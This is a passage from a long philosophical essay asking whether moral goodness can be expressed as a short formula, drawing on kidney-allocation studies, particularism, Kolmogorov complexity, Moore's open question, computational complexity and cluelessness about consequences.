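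A formula can agree more closely with people's judgements without being more morally accurate. The formula also predicted judgements better when the researchers added terms comparing men with women, fat people with fit people, and high-status people with low-status people. In a further experiment, participants choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11 to 28 percentage points less often than other people. A formula that reproduced these preferences would predict judgements well, but few people would call it a better account of goodness for that reason.

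Fitting one formula to millions of people also confuses departures from addition with disagreement about the weights. Research on kidney allocation avoids this by fitting a separate formula to each person. Cousins and colleagues used data from two studies, with 15 and 40 participants, in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on four or five features such as the number of dependents and the years of life that a transplant would add. On choices held back for testing, a plain weighted sum predicted 90 per cent correctly in the first study and 89 per cent in the second. A model that let one feature alter the effect of the others, and allowed curves and thresholds, predicted 90 per cent correctly in both. The difference between the models is much smaller than the variation between participants.

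Interactions did appear in individual cases. For one participant, extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The more flexible model captured this, but it predicted that person's choices only slightly more accurately than the plain sum (78 per cent compared with 76 per cent).

People's reasoning looks much less additive in interviews. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making*, asked 20 Americans to explain their choices between kidney patients. Half of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules, such as asking only whether a patient had any dependents. Such a rule is compatible with addition in Debreu's sense, because the function for dependents can jump at one dependent and then stay flat. Other reasoning was incompatible with addition. Two participants said that children should count only if the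 children, or the patient, were young. Another gave more weight to time on the waiting list because the two patients were similar in other respects, a shortcut much like the one Voorhoeve found in comparisons of pain.

The interviewers offered participants five descriptions of how people decide. Many said the closest to their own method was to give each feature a weight and add up the weights. They could say which features weighed more, but not by how much. Keswani and colleagues concluded that linear models do not capture how people reason about such cases. The accuracy figures from Cousins and colleagues are compatible with that conclusion, because two methods can reach mostly the same choices in different ways.

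No fixed formula could match all of these judgements, because people sometimes answer the same question differently. In *Moral Change or Noise*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 404 people who each completed three to five sessions of 60 kidney allocation choices. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a different order each time. On average, participants changed their answers to these between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice, and more often where more features conflicted. If someone departs from their usual answer to a repeated choice one time in ten, a formula that always returns the same verdict can match at most 90 per cent of their answers to it. Some of a weighted sum's errors may therefore come from inconsistent answers, and adding interactions to the formula would not remove them.

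A formula may even be more reliable than the person it imitates. In all five of Dawes's comparisons, a sum fitted to the judges' own predictions was more accurate than the judges. The same could be true of moral judgements, since some of the changed answers in the kidney study may have come from tiredness or inattention. But others may have been improvements on the first answer. Dawes could check his formulas against grades and diagnoses, whereas there is no comparable record of which patient should have received the kidney.

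## Whether a short formula can say what goodness is

A weighted sum that predicts nine out of ten of a person's choices imitates that person well, but a statement of what goodness is can have no exceptions. Even a formula with no exceptions may not be enough. In Nim, the player about to move is in a losing position exactly when the pile sizes, written in binary, have an even number of ones in every column. This rule is always right, but what makes the position losing is that the opponent can take the last match whatever the player does. A formula for goodness could likewise be right in every case without identifying what makes things good.

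### Moral knowledge without a code

The best-known argument that no formula gets every verdict right is in McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He begins with the kind person, who pays attention to other people's feelings. Sometimes a plan will upset one person, but what matters is someone else's right. Anyone who always spared people's feelings would then act wrongly, so real kindness includes the ability to notice when fairness matters more. McDowell thinks the same is true of every virtue, and that virtue is a single ability to see what a situation requires.

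McDowell finds it implausible that what a virtuous person knows, or any adult moral outlook, could be written down as a code. He cites Aristotle's view that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. However carefully people drew up a code, they would meet cases in which applying it mechanically struck them as wrong. This could happen even if they had not changed their minds, because the code may never have captured what they thought.

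McDowell's account also rules out fixed weights. A weighted sum would subtract something for danger every time. According to McDowell, danger is "silenced" for a brave person, so that here and now it gives her no reason to run away, not even one that her reasons for acting outweigh. A virtuous person doesn't follow a fixed ranking of concerns either. Someone who misses a party to comfort a friend does so because the friend's trouble stands out as the important fact, and McDowell denies that general rankings could settle in advance which fact should stand out.

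McDowell argues that people can make consistent moral judgements, treating like cases alike, without a rule that specifies which cases are alike. He uses an example from Wittgenstein in which a pupil learns to add 2 and continues the series correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004 and 1008 and sees nothing different in what he is doing. His answers up to 1000 fitted both the ordinary rule and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". Repeating the instruction may not help, because he may understand the words in the same odd way. McDowell thinks people continue the series alike because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, moral judgement is no less rational for depending on it openly.

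This answers the worry, but it does not show that morality lacks a formula. Wittgenstein's point applies equally to adding 2, which has a very short formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that traditional moral theorists would have little to fear from an argument that leaves their principles no worse off than the basic rules of logic. The case against a moral formula therefore rests on McDowell's prediction that a counterexample will turn up for every code. The problems with simple rules for population size and with additive lists of moral factors are some evidence for this prediction. But people also see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, often without being able to state the rule it breaks, and grammar may still have rules.

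### Considerations that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, supports a similar conclusion. Particularism is the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. Dancy argues for it from the holism of reasons, the claim that a fact that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example about belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the fact that it looks red is a reason to believe that it is blue. It is no longer any reason to believe that the thing is red, not even an outweighed one. Reasons for action can change in the same way. That an act is illegal is often a reason not to do it, but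 if the law interferes in private life, its illegality can be a reason to do it in protest.

Moore claimed that one good thing, pleasure, is sometimes bad, as when it is malicious. Holism is more general: any reason in favor of one act could count against another. It therefore threatens even principles as modest as Ross's, such as the principle that breaking a promise always counts against an act, whether or not the act is wrong overall.

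The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that holism is compatible with exact principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a funny remark, with some details added, shows how.

| Situation | What the remark's being funny does |
|---|---|
| Friends at dinner would be glad to laugh | Counts in favour of making it |
| Mourners at a funeral would be sorry to laugh | Counts against making it |
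| Nobody present would understand it | Makes no difference |

As holism predicts, whether funniness counts for or against a remark depends on the case. Yet one sentence covers all three cases: funniness counts for a remark if the listeners would be glad to laugh, against it if they would be sorry to, and otherwise not at all. More generally, Schroeder (2007) argues in *A Matter of Principle* that an exceptionless principle only has to divide the possible cases into those where a fact counts in favour, those where it counts against and those where it does neither, and that quite a simple principle might do this.

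A particularist could answer with the example of friends who would be glad to laugh at someone's stammer, and the rule would then need another clause. Holism leaves open whether a finite number of clauses would be enough. Richard Holton has suggested that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all.

Some philosophers keep principles short by hedging them. Holton reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle takes over. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say that lying is wrong in normal conditions. Conditions are abnormal when a murderer at the door asks for information, or in a game where deception is part of the fun. Hedged principles are easy to remember, but an evaluation function would have to determine whether the hedge applies, and the short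 wording leaves out how to do that.

Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz deny that the same reason can count for an act in one case and against it in another. They could say that the full reason for making the remark is that it would give people a laugh they would welcome, which always counts in favour. Each term in the formula then keeps a fixed sign, positive or negative, but becomes longer. If each reason must include every relevant circumstance, the same reason may hardly ever occur twice.

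Selim Berker argued in 2007 that particularists must deny that any finite rule leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict. This gives them a difficulty of their own, because to call something a reason is to say that it "counts in favour" of an act, and it is hard to explain what counting in favour means without a rule for how reasons combine.

### Patterns that people can learn

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that moral words must follow some pattern. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, they describe someone whose moral judgement changes as she learns more facts. She judges an act wrong when she learns that it broke a promise, right when she learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and wrong again when she learns that many more people died as a result.

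Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the rest of their argument before criticising it. People learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. This would be inexplicable if wrong acts had nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms. The common feature may be complicated and may consist of alternatives. For example, some games have feature F₁, others F₂ and others F₃, so all games have F₁ or F₂ or F₃.

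Tsu collects several objections. Jay Garfield argued that people can learn a pattern only if it is short and clear, yet nobody has convincingly stated one even for "game". The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. This suggests that they compare things with typical examples rather than check for a feature common to all birds, which penguins would have as much as robins.

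McDowell answers that the pattern may lie in the people who apply the word. Tsu illustrates this with filial piety, the respect children owe their parents. In Chinese culture, an elderly son who dances in colourful costume before his aged parents shows filial piety. An outsider could watch him several times, notice what the performances had in common and still have no idea why they showed filial piety. McDowell also thinks a hidden formula would make learning more mysterious, because the pupil would have to guess it from a handful of examples.

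People's brains are finite and somehow produce verdicts on new cases, which makes it hard to believe that there is no pattern. This argument does not show that the pattern is short. In *Rules*, Churchland proposes that moral knowledge consists of the strengths of the connections between brain cells. Experience adjusts these strengths until the brain can match a new situation to a familiar type, such as theft. He describes a relative who lost all use of language after a stroke and could no longer understand a rule, but still comforted tearful children and shared out pastries fairly.

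Churchland explains the mechanism with a small artificial network that recognises emotions in faces. It has 4,096 input cells, each connected to 80 cells in a middle layer, which makes 327,680 connections. The middle layer feeds five output cells, one for each emotion. Training sets the strength of every connection, and no part of the network corresponds to a rule such as "a raised mouth means happiness".

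A moral network of this kind would be an evaluation function, since it would take in a description of a situation and return a verdict, but it would not be a short formula. If one character records the strength of each connection, the small network already fills about 55,000 words. Churchland puts the number of connections in a human brain at over 100 trillion, which would fill about 170 million books of 100,000 words each. Much of that has nothing to do with morality. Churchland's evidence also concerns how people reach their verdicts, so it doesn't rule out a much shorter formula that gives the same ones. For example, a network could need thousands of connections to play Nim perfectly, although the rule for perfect play takes a few lines.

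### Measuring the length of a formula

Computer scientists have a precise measure of how short a formula can be. Let V be a rule that gives a verdict on every option, and let L be a programming language. The description length of V, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is

K(V) = the length in bits of the shortest program in L that returns the right verdict on every option.

There is no limit on how long the program may run. Anyone can show that a description length is small by producing a short program, but showing that it is large is much harder, because there is no general method for proving that a shorter program does not exist. Philosophers' failure to find a short moral code is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

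Suppose ten yes-or-no factors describe every act, and each of their 1,024 combinations is either right or wrong. A complete list of verdicts takes 1,024 bits. A rule such as "wrong if three or more factors are present" takes far fewer, but most lists follow no such rule. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible lists and fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ programs shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one list in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. People's ability to extend moral words to new cases suggests that the list of moral verdicts is one of the few that a much shorter rule can produce.

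The same example shows that a short formula can be right nine times out of ten about something that has no short exact formula. Suppose a short rule gets about 90 per cent of the 1,024 combinations right and the other 102 or so wrong, with no pattern in its errors. It takes ten bits to pick out one combination, so correcting the errors one by one takes about 1,020 bits, almost as many as the original list. Even the most compact way of recording the errors would need more than 470 bits.

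Description length also depends on the language used. "Maximise welfare" is two words long only because the reader is expected to know what welfare is.

| Vocabulary available | A statement of the view that only pleasure is good | What remains to be defined |
|---|---|---|
| Includes "welfare", defined as pleasure minus pain | Maximise welfare | Nothing |
| Ordinary words for experiences | Maximise pleasure minus pain | How to measure the two |
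| Physics only | Maximise the total over all physical states that amount to pleasure, minus those that amount to pain | Which states those are, which may take volumes |

Philosophers often use the invented word "grue" to show that a definition's simplicity depends on the language it is written in. Something is grue if it looks green when examined up to today, or blue when examined later. English speakers need this long definition for "grue" because they already have a word for "green". In a language that had words for "grue" and its opposite (blue up to today, green later) but none for "green", "green" would need the long definition.

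A theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B,

K(V in A) ≤ K(V in B) + c,

where c is the length of a program in A that translates from B. The number c is the same for every V. This helps little with goodness. Suppose B has a one-symbol command that returns the goodness of any option. Goodness is then as short as possible in B, but the translator has to define that command in A, so c is at least about as large as the description length of goodness in A.

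A claim that goodness is simple or complex must therefore specify the vocabulary used to describe it, usually ordinary descriptive language without moral words. If "just" and "kind" were allowed, "be just and kind" would be a very short code, but applying it would require the judgement that McDowell thinks nobody can codify. Non-moral words can also lack a short definition in other terms. Tsu's example is "jade", which names two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that general factors unrelated to evaluation can explain why evaluative words don't correspond to non-evaluative ones.

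### Whether human values have a short description

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, argued in *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) that human values cannot be compressed into a simple function. He was answering people who thought they had found the one simple goal that would make a superintelligent machine safe. He claimed that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity because the brain contains "a thousand shards of desire", and people do not derive any of these desires from the others. A mother, for example, does not love her daughter because she has worked out that doing so serves some more general end. Yudkowsky thought that expecting to reduce morality to a simple function was like expecting to compress a large computer file to ten bits.

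Yudkowsky had met a proposal that the machine should maximise complexity. Its advocate claimed that the machine would encourage mothers to love their children, because such relationships are complex. Yudkowsky objected that the machine would go on to look for something more complex than a mother's love. He also pointed out that the advocate was using parental love to recommend complexity, whereas someone who valued only complexity would argue that a mother's love matters only because it is complex and would matter less if it became simpler.

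Yudkowsky's evidence supports a weaker conclusion than his comparison with ten bits suggests. If twenty words are enough to describe each of a thousand desires, the whole list takes 20,000 words. That is far too long for a compact formula but tiny compared with the contents of a brain, though rules for settling conflicts between the desires could make it much longer. A short rule might also cover all the desires even though people do not derive them from one another, just as a child can memorise 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 without noticing that they are squares.

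A formula can also refer to desires without listing them. "Satisfy people's desires as far as possible" is short because the people are part of the situation being scored, so a program could read their desires from its input. The thousand shards would then be data for the formula and wouldn't add to its length. But under this formula, a mother's love is good only because someone wants it, and a sadist's wish to watch suffering also counts. Counting only the desires people would keep after informed reflection might exclude the sadist's, but someone would have to define informed reflection.

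Hedonists have a different reply, which is that Yudkowsky's thesis is about what people want, while theirs is about what is good. People may want many unrelated things even if getting them is good only because of the pleasure it brings. Complicated desires can arise under a simple standard. Natural selection favoured human desires because people who had them tended to leave more descendants, but people who love their children are not aiming at that, and nobody need think that goodness consists in it.

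Yudkowsky's point about the direction of argument is still a problem for hedonists, who cannot recommend pleasure on the ground that a world full of pleasure would also contain love and friendship. If a drug would give a mother slightly more pleasure than her love for her daughter does, and leave nobody else worse off, a consistent hedonist must say that swapping the love for the drug would be an improvement. Most people would deny that. The hedonist can answer that evolution gave people parental love, so they would think it valuable in itself whether or not it is. But evolution also made people like pleasure, so the belief that pleasure is good is open to the same doubt.

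Whether a short formula can say what goodness is depends largely on how goodness relates to what people value. If things are good because people value them, and people's values are complex, then goodness is complex too, except to the extent that a formula can refer to those values without listing them. If goodness is independent of people's attitudes, the number of desires people have does not determine how long a formula for goodness must be.

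### Moore's open question

Moore's most famous argument applies even to a formula that gets every verdict right. In *Principia Ethica*, the book of 1903 in which he discussed organic unities, he argued that every definition of "good" is mistaken. Take the definition "good means pleasant":

1. If the definition is correct, "Is what is pleasant good?" asks the same thing as "Is what is pleasant pleasant?"
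2. Anyone who understands "Is what is pleasant pleasant?" knows that the answer is yes.
3. A person can understand "Is what is pleasant good?" perfectly well and still wonder about the answer.
4. So the questions differ, and "good" does not mean "pleasant".

Moore thought the same argument would refute any other definition. He concluded that goodness is a simple property, like yellow, which people can recognise but not define.

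Moore accepted an exact principle in ethics, that the right act is the one that produces the most good. He argued that a short formula cannot give the meaning of "good", but his argument is compatible with one that correctly lists everything that is good.

One objection is that a correct definition need not be obvious. People use the word "game" competently but cannot define it, so they might well doubt a correct definition if someone offered one. The feeling that a question is open would then be weak evidence about meaning.

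According to a more influential reply, "good" and "pleasant" differ in meaning, but this doesn't settle what goodness is. Two expressions with different meanings can refer to the same thing, and we can discover through inquiry that they do. For thousands of years before chemists discovered water's composition, a competent speaker could have wondered whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Goodness might similarly turn out to be pleasure or some more complicated natural property.

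It is less clear what inquiry could establish this. Speakers agreed on samples of water and used the word for whatever the samples were made of, so chemists knew what to analyse. In ethics, people disagree about which things are good. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued that there is a further difference. If the rivers on another planet contained some other compound, which the inhabitants called "water", visitors from Earth would decide that the word had a different meaning there. But suppose the inhabitants used "good" to praise things and guide their choices, as people on Earth do, but their use of it depended on obedience to certain rules, while use on Earth depended on welfare. Visitors would then think that the inhabitants disagreed with them about what is good. If that is correct, one cannot discover what goodness is by finding out which property people's use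 of the word depends on.

The example of water shows that Moore did not rule out every identity between goodness and a natural property. But it does not establish one, and no proposed definition of "morally right" in wholly non-moral terms has won wide agreement.

### What accompanies goodness and what explains it

Two properties can always occur together and still be different. A triangle has equal sides if and only if it has equal angles, but having equal sides is not the same property as having equal angles. Similarly, some feature might be present in every possible good thing and absent from everything else without being goodness itself.

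Such a feature is easy to construct if length does not matter. Most moral philosophers accept supervenience, the principle that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If they are right, one could fully describe every possible situation in which an act is right and join the descriptions with "or". The result might be infinitely long, but it would have no exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, generalists and particularists mostly agree that this would not be a moral principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. Scores that consequentializers copy from a theory's verdicts have a similar defect.

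A short formula can pick out all and only the good things without stating what makes them good. Suppose that an infallible judge approves of all good things and nothing else. "What the judge approves of" would then be brief and exact. But if she approves of things because they are good, her approval is only a sign of their goodness. Some religious thinkers believe the reverse about God, that acts are wrong because God forbids them. Both accounts give the same verdict on every act, so no collection of verdicts could show which is correct.

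Schroeder thinks that Dancy cares mainly about explanation, and that this is why McKeever and Ridge's reply did not satisfy him. Dancy can admit that exceptionless generalisations are compatible with holism, but he objects that they would be "cosmic accidents", true without any deeper reason. McKeever and Ridge answer that whether they are accidents depends on what goodness is. If being good and being non-malicious pleasure are the same property, then it is no accident that pleasure is good except when it is malicious, even though pleasure counts towards goodness in some cases and against it in others.

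Philosophers also disagree about how a moral principle could explain why an act is wrong. Gideon Rosen holds that the principle is part of what makes the act wrong, much as the law is part of what makes parking in a certain street illegal. Berker holds that ordinary facts about the act, such as the pain it causes, are enough to make it wrong, and that the principle only identifies which facts do so. On either view, the principle has to pick out the features that matter and leave out those that merely accompany them.

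## Calculating the consequences of an action

Even if philosophers agreed on an exact formula for goodness, people would still have to apply it. Total utilitarianism can be stated in one line, but applying it means working out every consequence of each available act, however distant in place or time.

### Mill's almanac

Critics of utilitarianism complained that nobody has time, before acting, to calculate how an act will affect general happiness. John Stuart Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that sailors don't calculate the Nautical Almanac at sea either. The almanac is a yearly book of tables from which a navigator can look up the position of the sun, moon, planets and major stars at any second of the coming year. Sailors take it with them already calculated, and Mill argued that people likewise go through life with their minds made up on the common questions of right and wrong. In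 his comparison, utilitarianism corresponds to astronomy and everyday moral rules correspond to the tables.

Dennett argued in *The Moral First Aid Manual* (1986), a lecture at the University of Michigan, that the comparison is misleading in three ways:

- Astronomers agree on their theory, but no ethical theory has won comparable acceptance.
- Navigators have methods that give them an answer in time to use it, and nobody has such a method for ethics.
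- Astronomers derive their tables from their theory, whereas people have only guessed that everyday moral rules would follow from utilitarianism.

He allowed one arguable exception to the last point. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had derived the rule "Tit for Tat", under which people cooperate at first, punish a betrayal with a betrayal, and return to cooperation when the other side does. But the derivation works only under certain conditions, such as the parties caring enough about their future dealings.

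Dennett thought weather forecasting was a better comparison. Forecasters of the time divided the atmosphere over North America into about 100,000 cells and described each by a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. They understood fairly well how neighbouring cells affect one another, but a forecast for tomorrow is useless if it takes 36 hours to compute. Dennett imagined a weather bureau with a proven method that needs a month to predict the next day's weather. The staff never use it, and instead look at the maps, apply their favourite sayings about red skies and groundhogs, and vote. He said ethics has the same problem and also lacks an agreed theory. Its rules are more like *The Old Farmer's Almanac*, a collection of wise sayings and precepts, than the Nautical Almanac.

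Rules not derived from a theory can still be good, as the maxims behind Shannon's chess weights were. But chess players could test those maxims against the results of games, and Dennett's forecasters could check whether it rained. Mill relied on long human experience to test moral rules. People can learn from experience that broken promises cause resentment within a week, but they can learn much less from it about the total effect of broken promises on happiness.

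### No checkmate

Chess programs cope with a shortage of time by searching a few moves ahead and ignoring unpromising lines. Dennett objected to applying this method to the consequences of actions because "there is no checkmate in life", and so no final result from which to reason backwards to the true value of what came before.

It is also unclear how far ahead to look. Chess programs can wait for a quiet position before scoring it, but Dennett thought people had no comparable principle to rely on in real life. His example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down. Someone who had foreseen the accident as a possible result of a plan would have needed to give it a weight, but Dennett could not tell whether that weight should have been positive or negative. By 1986 things had been quiet for years, and he thought people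 still had no idea whether the accident had been good or bad. For example, it might have prevented a worse accident by making other reactors safer, or it might have led power companies to burn more coal.

Dennett said that many sceptics compare consequentialism to the stock-market advice to buy low and sell high. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that such advice isn't empty, because it would be bad advice for someone who wanted to lose money. Dennett agreed, but still reported the sceptics' complaint that nobody can use it. He thought followers of Kant were no better off. Kant's test is whether everyone could act on the principle behind an act, but one can describe that principle in endlessly many ways, and the test does not determine which description to use.

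### How fast the work grows

Dennett claimed informally that ethics has no feasible method. Stenseke makes this claim more precise with complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size of the problem. If a problem has *n* parts, a method that takes *n*² steps runs in polynomial time, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps runs in exponential time. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the first method handles 60 parts in about four millionths of a second, and the second takes about 37 years. With 90 parts, the first takes about eight millionths of a second and the second about 39 billion years. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some polynomial-time method solves it.

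Two terms, NP-hard and undecidable, describe problems beyond that limit. Some problems have answers that are easy to check but apparently hard to find. For instance, anyone can check by addition that certain numbers from a long list add up to zero, but nobody knows a fast way to find such numbers in every list. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also provide a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. A problem is undecidable if no procedure, however long it runs, gives the right answer in every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop is undecidable.

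Stenseke begins with an agent who can ask an oracle for the moral value of any plan, so the agent doesn't have to predict anything and only has to find the best plan. The table shows how many plans the agent must ask about if a plan's value can differ from the sum of the values of its actions.

| Possible actions | Plans with one action | Up to two actions, in any order | Any number of actions, in any order | Any number of actions, where order matters |
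|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The order of actions often matters. Warning a village before opening a dam has different results from warning it afterward. At a billion questions a second, the agent with twenty actions would need about 210 years to ask about every ordered plan.

Real agents have no oracle and must estimate what causes what. A common tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a probability that depends on its causes. Stenseke's example has eight events, including rain, a public holiday, stressed train operators, a runaway trolley and someone pulling a lever. When a network can have any shape, calculating exact probabilities is NP-hard, and so is approximating them. Some shapes are much easier. If sixty yes-or-no events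 form a single chain, each causing only the next, a program can find the probability of the last one in roughly 240 steps, even though the events have 2⁶⁰ possible combinations.

The problem becomes harder when the agent sees only part of the situation and must act repeatedly while it changes. The agent needs a policy that specifies what to do after every possible sequence of observations. If each step brings one of two observations, there are about a million possible sequences after twenty steps. With a fixed end date, finding the best policy belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. The problem is undecidable when there is no end date, and utilitarianism counts welfare however far in the future it occurs.

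Checking a plan against rules about acts is easier by this measure. Lindner and colleagues found in 2020 that the time needed grows only in proportion to the plan's size, while the utilitarian check belongs to the same very hard class as the problem with a fixed end date. Stenseke adds that following a rule is easy only for an agent who can already tell which acts fall under it. Applying "Do not harm others", for example, takes much of the causal knowledge that the rule seemed to make unnecessary.

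### What the worst case leaves open

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The argument concerns calculation in general, so it would apply equally to people who tried to calculate. But these results describe the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, no fast method solves every instance of it (assuming P ≠ NP), but the instances people meet may be small or have a convenient structure. Someone with four possible actions has at most 64 plans to consider. Even an undecidable problem can have many easy instances.

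A nearly optimal answer may be easy to find even when the best one is hard to find. For some NP-hard problems, fast methods guarantee a result within a fixed distance of the optimum. Stenseke warns that this distance can be large. For example, the best act might have a value of 100 while the best approximation finds one with a value of 50. For other problems, including calculating probabilities in arbitrary networks, even finding an approximation with a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard. Simplifying the network enough will always make the calculation easy, but the answer then describes the simplified network and may be wrong about the world.

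Chess programs play extremely well without searching every possible line of play. So although complexity results rule out always applying the exact formula, they don't rule out choosing well with an approximate one. How well an approximation can work depends on whether people can learn enough about the effects that matter.

### Cluelessness

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people know almost nothing about the long-term effects of their actions, and that consequentialism therefore fails as a moral theory. A doctor who saved a pregnant woman several centuries ago may have saved an ancestor of Hitler. Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* that trivial acts also have such effects. Stopping to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and they delay others in turn. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly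 means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. Everything the resulting child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a consequence of helping the old lady.

The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart suggested that remote consequences soon fade to nothing, like ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects this because the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation. A simple model shows why the good and bad effects probably won't cancel out, as others have hoped they would. Suppose helping the old lady is worth 1, and the later effects are a million independent events, each equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1. The later effects will typically add up to about 800 in either direction, and the chance that they sum to exactly zero is below one in a thousand. Helping has about a 50.04 per cent chance of turning out better than not helping.

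Yet the expected value of helping is still exactly 1, because each later event is as likely to be good as bad. Helping could lead to a dictator in the twenty-second century, for example, but not helping could do so just as plausibly. Greaves calls such cases simple. People cannot know which act will turn out best, but they can still choose by expected value, which the unforeseeable effects do not change.

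Lenman had objected that this reasoning needs a principle of indifference, on which possibilities are equally probable if no evidence favours any of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. The chance that a book of unknown colour is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if they are red, blue, green, yellow and so on. Greaves replies that this only shows that the principle needs restrictions, though she admits that nobody yet knows how to state them. One half is still the reasonable probability of heads for a coin one knows nothing about, and she thinks the case of the old lady is similar. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues that nobody can defend the principle independently, but that all practical reasoning depends on it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's paper,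 *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, denies that any such principle is necessary, because saving a child is a reason to act and ignorance of the distant future is not a reason against it.

Greaves thinks a different group of cases does present a serious problem. In these complex cases, there are reasons to expect one act's unforeseeable effects to be systematically better than another's, other reasons to expect them to be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But preventing those deaths also affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad.

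To put illustrative numbers on this, let a donation give one child 60 more years of good life, and let its effect through population be worth either +100 or −100. If *p* is the probability that the effect is good, the expected value is

60 + 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 40.

At *p* = 0.5, the population effects cancel and the donation is worth 60. But unlike the stories about dictators, the arguments for and against a larger population are not symmetrical, so there is no particular reason to choose 0.5. If any probability from 0.1 to 0.9 is reasonable, the expected value could be anywhere from −20 to +140, and we can't tell whether it is positive or negative.

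Greaves considers whether people in this position should keep the whole range of probabilities. One rule then permits an act unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range, so the donor may give or not. A stricter rule permits an act only if no alternative is better on any of them, so both giving and not giving are wrong. On another view, it is indeterminate which acts are permissible. None of these rules gives a reason to donate. A sceptic can reply that each person should settle on one probability and act on it, but two equally careful people with the same evidence may then reach opposite decisions.

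Philosophers still disagree about how much trouble this causes. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. People may be unable to prove that the world exists independently of their minds, but few conclude that it doesn't. Likewise, ignorance of consequences does not show that consequences are not what makes acts right. Slater (2026), in *The Journal of Ethics*, considers a similar reply, that consequentialists could accept widespread ignorance of what is right and still hold that their theory is true. He also points out that the argument does not apply to "closed scenarios", cases described so that an act cannot have endless further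 effects, which might include a choice made an hour before the end of the world. These replies defend consequentialism as a criterion of rightness, but they do little to help someone decide whether to buy bednets.

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, raises a problem for the criterion itself. An act that nobody performs has no consequences, so comparing two options means comparing what would follow from each until the end of history. He argues that this comparison presupposes startling facts about what would have happened. If someone decides not to toss a coin, for example, there may be no fact about how it would have landed.

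In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues develop the common-sense idea that people should set aside the consequences they are clueless about and choose based on the rest. In the bednet example, a donor would set aside the effects on population and count the 60 years of life. This gives a clear answer, but the omitted effects may be larger than those counted, so the score is no longer an estimate of the total. Anyone who follows this approach needs a reason to choose based on something other than their best estimate of the total.

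### Arguments that keep reversing

A person might hope to overcome cluelessness by thinking longer. Bostrom described a difficulty with this, which he called a deliberation ladder: a series of considerations about the same goal, each of which reverses the conclusion drawn from the one before. His example of whether to vote, which the discussion of unsettled chess positions followed for four steps, goes on well beyond that. A formula helps to explain the reversals. Let *p* be the chance that one vote decides the election, *D* the difference between the candidates in total benefit, and *q* the chance that the voter supports the better candidate. A decisive vote gains *D* if the voter is right and loses *D* if the voter is wrong, so

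expected benefit = *p* × (2*q* − 1) × *D*.

The considerations in the table below are Bostrom's, and the numbers are illustrative. Voting takes an hour, *D* is worth 50 million hours of people's time, and *p* is one in five million from the third row on.

| Consideration | Expected benefit in hours | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Voting will put the better candidate in office | 50 million | Vote |
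| One vote almost never decides an election | Treated as 0 | Stay at home |
| A small chance matters when the stakes are so high | 10 | Vote |
| If the result is close, voters must be poor judges (*q* = 0.51) | 0.2 | Stay at home |
| This voter is a much better judge than most (*q* = 0.8) | 6 | Vote |
| Almost everyone believes that about themselves (*q* = 0.51) | 0.2 | Stay at home |

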